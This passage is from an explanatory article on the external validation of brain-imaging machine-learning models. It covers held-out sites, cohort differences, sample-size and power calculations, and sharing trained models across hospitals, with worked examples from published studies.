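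Some studies hold out each site in turn but still use a few of its cases to train or select the model. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TAC*, present a method for choosing training cases when a tumour-segmentation model is used at a new centre. They tested it on four of the 15 groups of cases in BraTS 2021. For each group, the method picked ten of the new centre's cases to label and add to the training set, and another five to 15 labelled cases from the centre helped choose the checkpoint. The average Dice score of 77.3% therefore measures how well a model can adapt to a centre that labels some of its own scans. A hospital that installed the model without labelling any scans might get a lower score.

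The four test sets contain 10, 14, 20 and 32 people. Chen and colleagues' method scored 1.8 Dice points higher than the best competing method, with the four sets weighted equally. If the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of eight points across people, the 95% interval for that lead is about ±2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Two of the four "centres" are collections named after a tumour type, lower-grade glioma and glioblastoma, so holding them out changes the disease as well as the source of the scans.

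### A UK Biobank model in three other cohorts

A held-out site is an easy test if the study has made all its sites alike. Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2025), in *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis*, trained networks to predict sex and age from structural MRI. They used 34,918 people from three UK Biobank centres for training and validation, then tested the networks on 12,472 people from a fourth centre, in Newcastle, and on three outside cohorts. The table shows results for their best network. The last column gives the age error of another network, DenseNet, as a rough baseline for a model that has learned nothing useful, because its predictions had almost no correlation with true age (0.11 at most).

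| Test set | People | Sex, AUC (95% interval) | Age error, years | DenseNet's age error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, Newcastle | 12,472 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 2.66 | 6.31 |
| Dallas Lifespan Brain Study | 108 | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 4.98 | 7.33 |
| Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, healthy volunteers | 108 | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) | 5.13 | 6.17 |
| IXI | 319 | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) | 5.81 | 7.29 |

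In Newcastle, the best network's age error was 3.7 years smaller than DenseNet's, but this advantage shrank to between 1.0 and 2.4 years in cohorts outside UK Biobank. The Newcastle test couldn't reveal this drop because all four centres used the same model of scanner and the same sequence.

The Newcastle data also couldn't show which network was best at identifying sex, because all three networks that Juglan and colleagues compared had an AUC of 1.00 there. On the Dallas cohort, their AUCs were 0.91, 0.87 and 0.67.

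The size of the drop is less certain than it appears in the table. UK Biobank's scans went through a standard processing pipeline, while Juglan and colleagues processed the outside scans themselves, so some of the drop may come from that difference. They also corrected the predicted ages with a regression on true ages, but did not say which people they fitted it to. If they used the test subjects, the reported age errors are too low.

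The Dallas results give some reason to suspect this. The error was 4.62 years for men, 4.85 for women and 4.98 for everyone, but an overall average can't be higher than both groups' averages. Fitting the correction separately to each group could explain the discrepancy. A difference in who was included could also explain it, since the cohort has 132 people in the abstract and 108 in the results.

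### Finding the cause of a drop

A new cohort usually has different people and scanners, and often different labels. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, predictions were substantially worse in two outside samples than in the Human Connectome Project, but participants in those samples had also taken different intelligence tests and done different tasks in the scanner. Any of these differences could have caused the drop. Age and sex are convenient for external tests because they mean the same thing in every cohort, whereas psychiatric diagnoses and hand-drawn tumour outlines depend on who made them.

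Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, avoided inconsistent labels by having one radiologist rate all 3,117 scans. The radiologist scored shrinkage around the hippocampus from 0 to 4, and a network called AVRA predicted these ratings. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

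After training on 1,568 scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's study that standardises its scanning, AVRA scored 0.70 on other ADNI scans. It scored 0.67 on 165 scans from one outside clinic and 0.34 on 101 from another. A team that tested only at the first clinic would have concluded that the model generalised well. Mårtensson and colleagues conclude that testing at one external centre isn't enough.

They also found a likely cause, which was that scans from the second clinic had visibly different contrast. The model consistently underestimated shrinkage in those scans. When the researchers replaced some of the ADNI training scans with scans from a wider range of hospitals, keeping the number of scans and the mix of ratings the same, agreement at that clinic rose to 0.58. A difference in disease seemed to matter less. The model trained on ADNI, where the patients have or may be developing Alzheimer's,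 agreed better with the radiologist on outside patients with other dementias (0.63 and 0.69) than on outside patients with Alzheimer's (0.51).

Researchers can isolate the effect of the scanner by scanning the same people on several machines. Mårtensson and colleagues had scans of 12 people, each scanned twice on three scanners in one day. AVRA's ratings were mostly consistent, but for some people they shifted on one of the three scanners. A small group works well here because each person is compared with themselves. The test couldn't show which ratings were right, because the radiologist hadn't rated these scans.

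Researchers also need to apply the same trained model in both cohorts. *Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* distinguishes this from repeating the analysis on the second cohort, which fits a new model. A new model that resembles the old one is evidence of a real association, but it doesn't show how well the old model predicts in new people.

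### Diffusion MRI models on unseen studies

The external tests in two diffusion MRI papers from 2026 are much broader than those of most earlier tractography models. A detailed diffusion scan can take nearly an hour, so Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *dMRI-F*, trained a model to predict 270 diffusion images from only six, using scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project. They tested it on another 200 people from that project and on 1,682 people from eight other datasets. The 1,682 were aged 10 to 95 and included healthy people and patients with several diseases.

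The model predicted the missing images better than PCConv, the strongest competing model, on every measure in all eight datasets. One dataset used a diffusion weighting strength that was absent from the training data. The predictions were compared with images the scanner had recorded, so the reference didn't depend on anyone's judgment. This is strong evidence that the model is better than PCConv across many kinds of scan. It is weaker evidence for "robust generalization", because a model can outperform another on every new dataset while both do much worse than on data from the same source as their training data.

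In *Generalizable field of view extension for diffusion MRI via conditional flow matching*, Rudravaram, Zuo and colleagues (2026) present a model for scans that cut off the top or bottom of the brain. It fills in the missing part, using a complete structural scan of the same person as a guide. They trained it on 3,103 people from five studies and tested it on 299 people from five others, with 25 to 70 from each.

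They removed 10 to 40 mm from complete scans, used the model to restore the missing part, and outlined seven white-matter bundles with separate software. They then compared these outlines with those from the complete scans. With 30 mm missing, the median Dice score after restoration was above 0.8 for every bundle. Without restoration, the median was as low as 0.28 for one bundle in the brainstem. With 40 mm missing, that bundle reached only about 0.64 even after restoration.

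The results show that the model helps on scans from new studies, but not how much worse it performs on them than on scans of new people from the training studies, because there is no comparable score for that group. The medians also combine all the test cohorts. The smallest cohort, of 25 critically ill patients, makes up 8% of the total, so the model could fail on all of them and the medians would barely change.

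### How many people an external cohort needs

An external cohort can be too small to be a useful test. *A connectome-based neural correlate of pediatric ADHD hyperactivity–impulsivity symptoms* tested its model on 18 children. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and a measured correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.78. The children also came from the same hospital as the training data and had the same type of scan, so the only planned difference was that they joined the study later.

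*Pain-free resting-state functional brain connectivity predicts individual pain sensitivity* describes a more demanding design, in which the researchers preregistered their tests and ran them at two other centres with different equipment and staff and some differences in procedure and language.

Power is the chance that a test gives a significant result when the model works. By the usual formula, 80% power requires about 85 external subjects if the true correlation between predicted and real values is 0.3, about 195 if it is 0.2, and about 780 if it is 0.1. These figures assume the model is already trained. A team planning a whole study also has to consider the size of the training set, because a small one produces a worse model and so lowers the correlation that the external test has to detect.

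Rosenblatt and colleagues, who also carried out the connectome leakage study, examined the sizes of training and external test sets in more than 900 million simulations based on real brain scans. For strong effects, a few hundred people in each set were enough. Medium and weak effects required hundreds to thousands in each, and most earlier external tests had been small enough to risk low power. Still, the correlation within a dataset was often within 0.2 of the correlation outside it, especially when the studies had collected data in similar ways. In Medical Xpress' *In probing brain-behavior nexus, big datasets are better* (2024), co-author Scheinost urges researchers to test on large external datasets whenever they can.

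Statistical significance is a low standard for a model that someone might use. *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* ranked brain connections by how useful they seemed for prediction, divided them into tenths, and trained a separate model on each tenth. When models of executive function (planning and self-control) were tested on about 428 people from another study, the correlation was 0.14 for the top tenth and 0.13 for the ninth. Both were significant, but a correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2% of the variation between people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.22. Since the two models shared no connections, their external results also didn't show that either had found the main brain basis of executive function.

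For models that might guide treatment, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the sample size from the precision required. Older rules of thumb call for at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to check calibration (whether predicted risks match observed ones). For an AUC of 0.75, 100 of each gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.07, which may be too wide to decide whether to use a model. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found simulation-based calculations more reliable than rules of thumb.

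One of Riley and colleagues' examples is a model that predicts the intensity of back pain from brain imaging and other measurements. Its developers tested it on 53 people and got an $R^2$ of 0.40, meaning that it explained 40% of the variation in pain. The approximate standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(R^2) = \sqrt{\frac{4R^2(1-R^2)^2}{n}},$$

which gives a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.60 for 53 people. Narrowing it to 0.35–0.45 would take 886 people. Checking calibration to the precision they chose would take only 258, so the required size depends on what the researchers want to know.

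### Sending the model to other hospitals

Many research groups can test a model on 30 people, though few can recruit 886. Flint and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers share their trained models so that others can test them on their own patients. The scans can stay in the hospital, which avoids many of the privacy problems of sharing medical data. The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge has used this approach for brain tumours by sending competitors' models to hospitals, which ran them on local scans and returned the scores.

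Spreading the test over many hospitals also makes the result more precise. Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 75% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. If $S$ hospitals each test $m$ people, the standard error of the overall accuracy is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{S} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{Sm}}.$$

Testing 300 people at one hospital gives a standard error of 8.4 points, while testing 30 at each of ten hospitals gives 3.6. A cohort of 30 that provides little evidence by itself can therefore be valuable as one of ten, if every hospital tests the same model.

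Mårtensson and colleagues released a trained version of AVRA in 2019. Rudravaram and colleagues promise to release the model's parameters in a software container, along with the programs needed to process a scan. This should remove one source of disagreement between sites, since each hospital would prepare its scans the same way.

The hospitals still have to agree on how to label their patients, and they should return each person's score as well as the average, so that an analyst can estimate the variation between people and between sites. Before they run the model, they also need to commit to reporting the result. If hospitals where it fails don't report their results, the pooled accuracy will be too high, just as it is when only successful studies are published.
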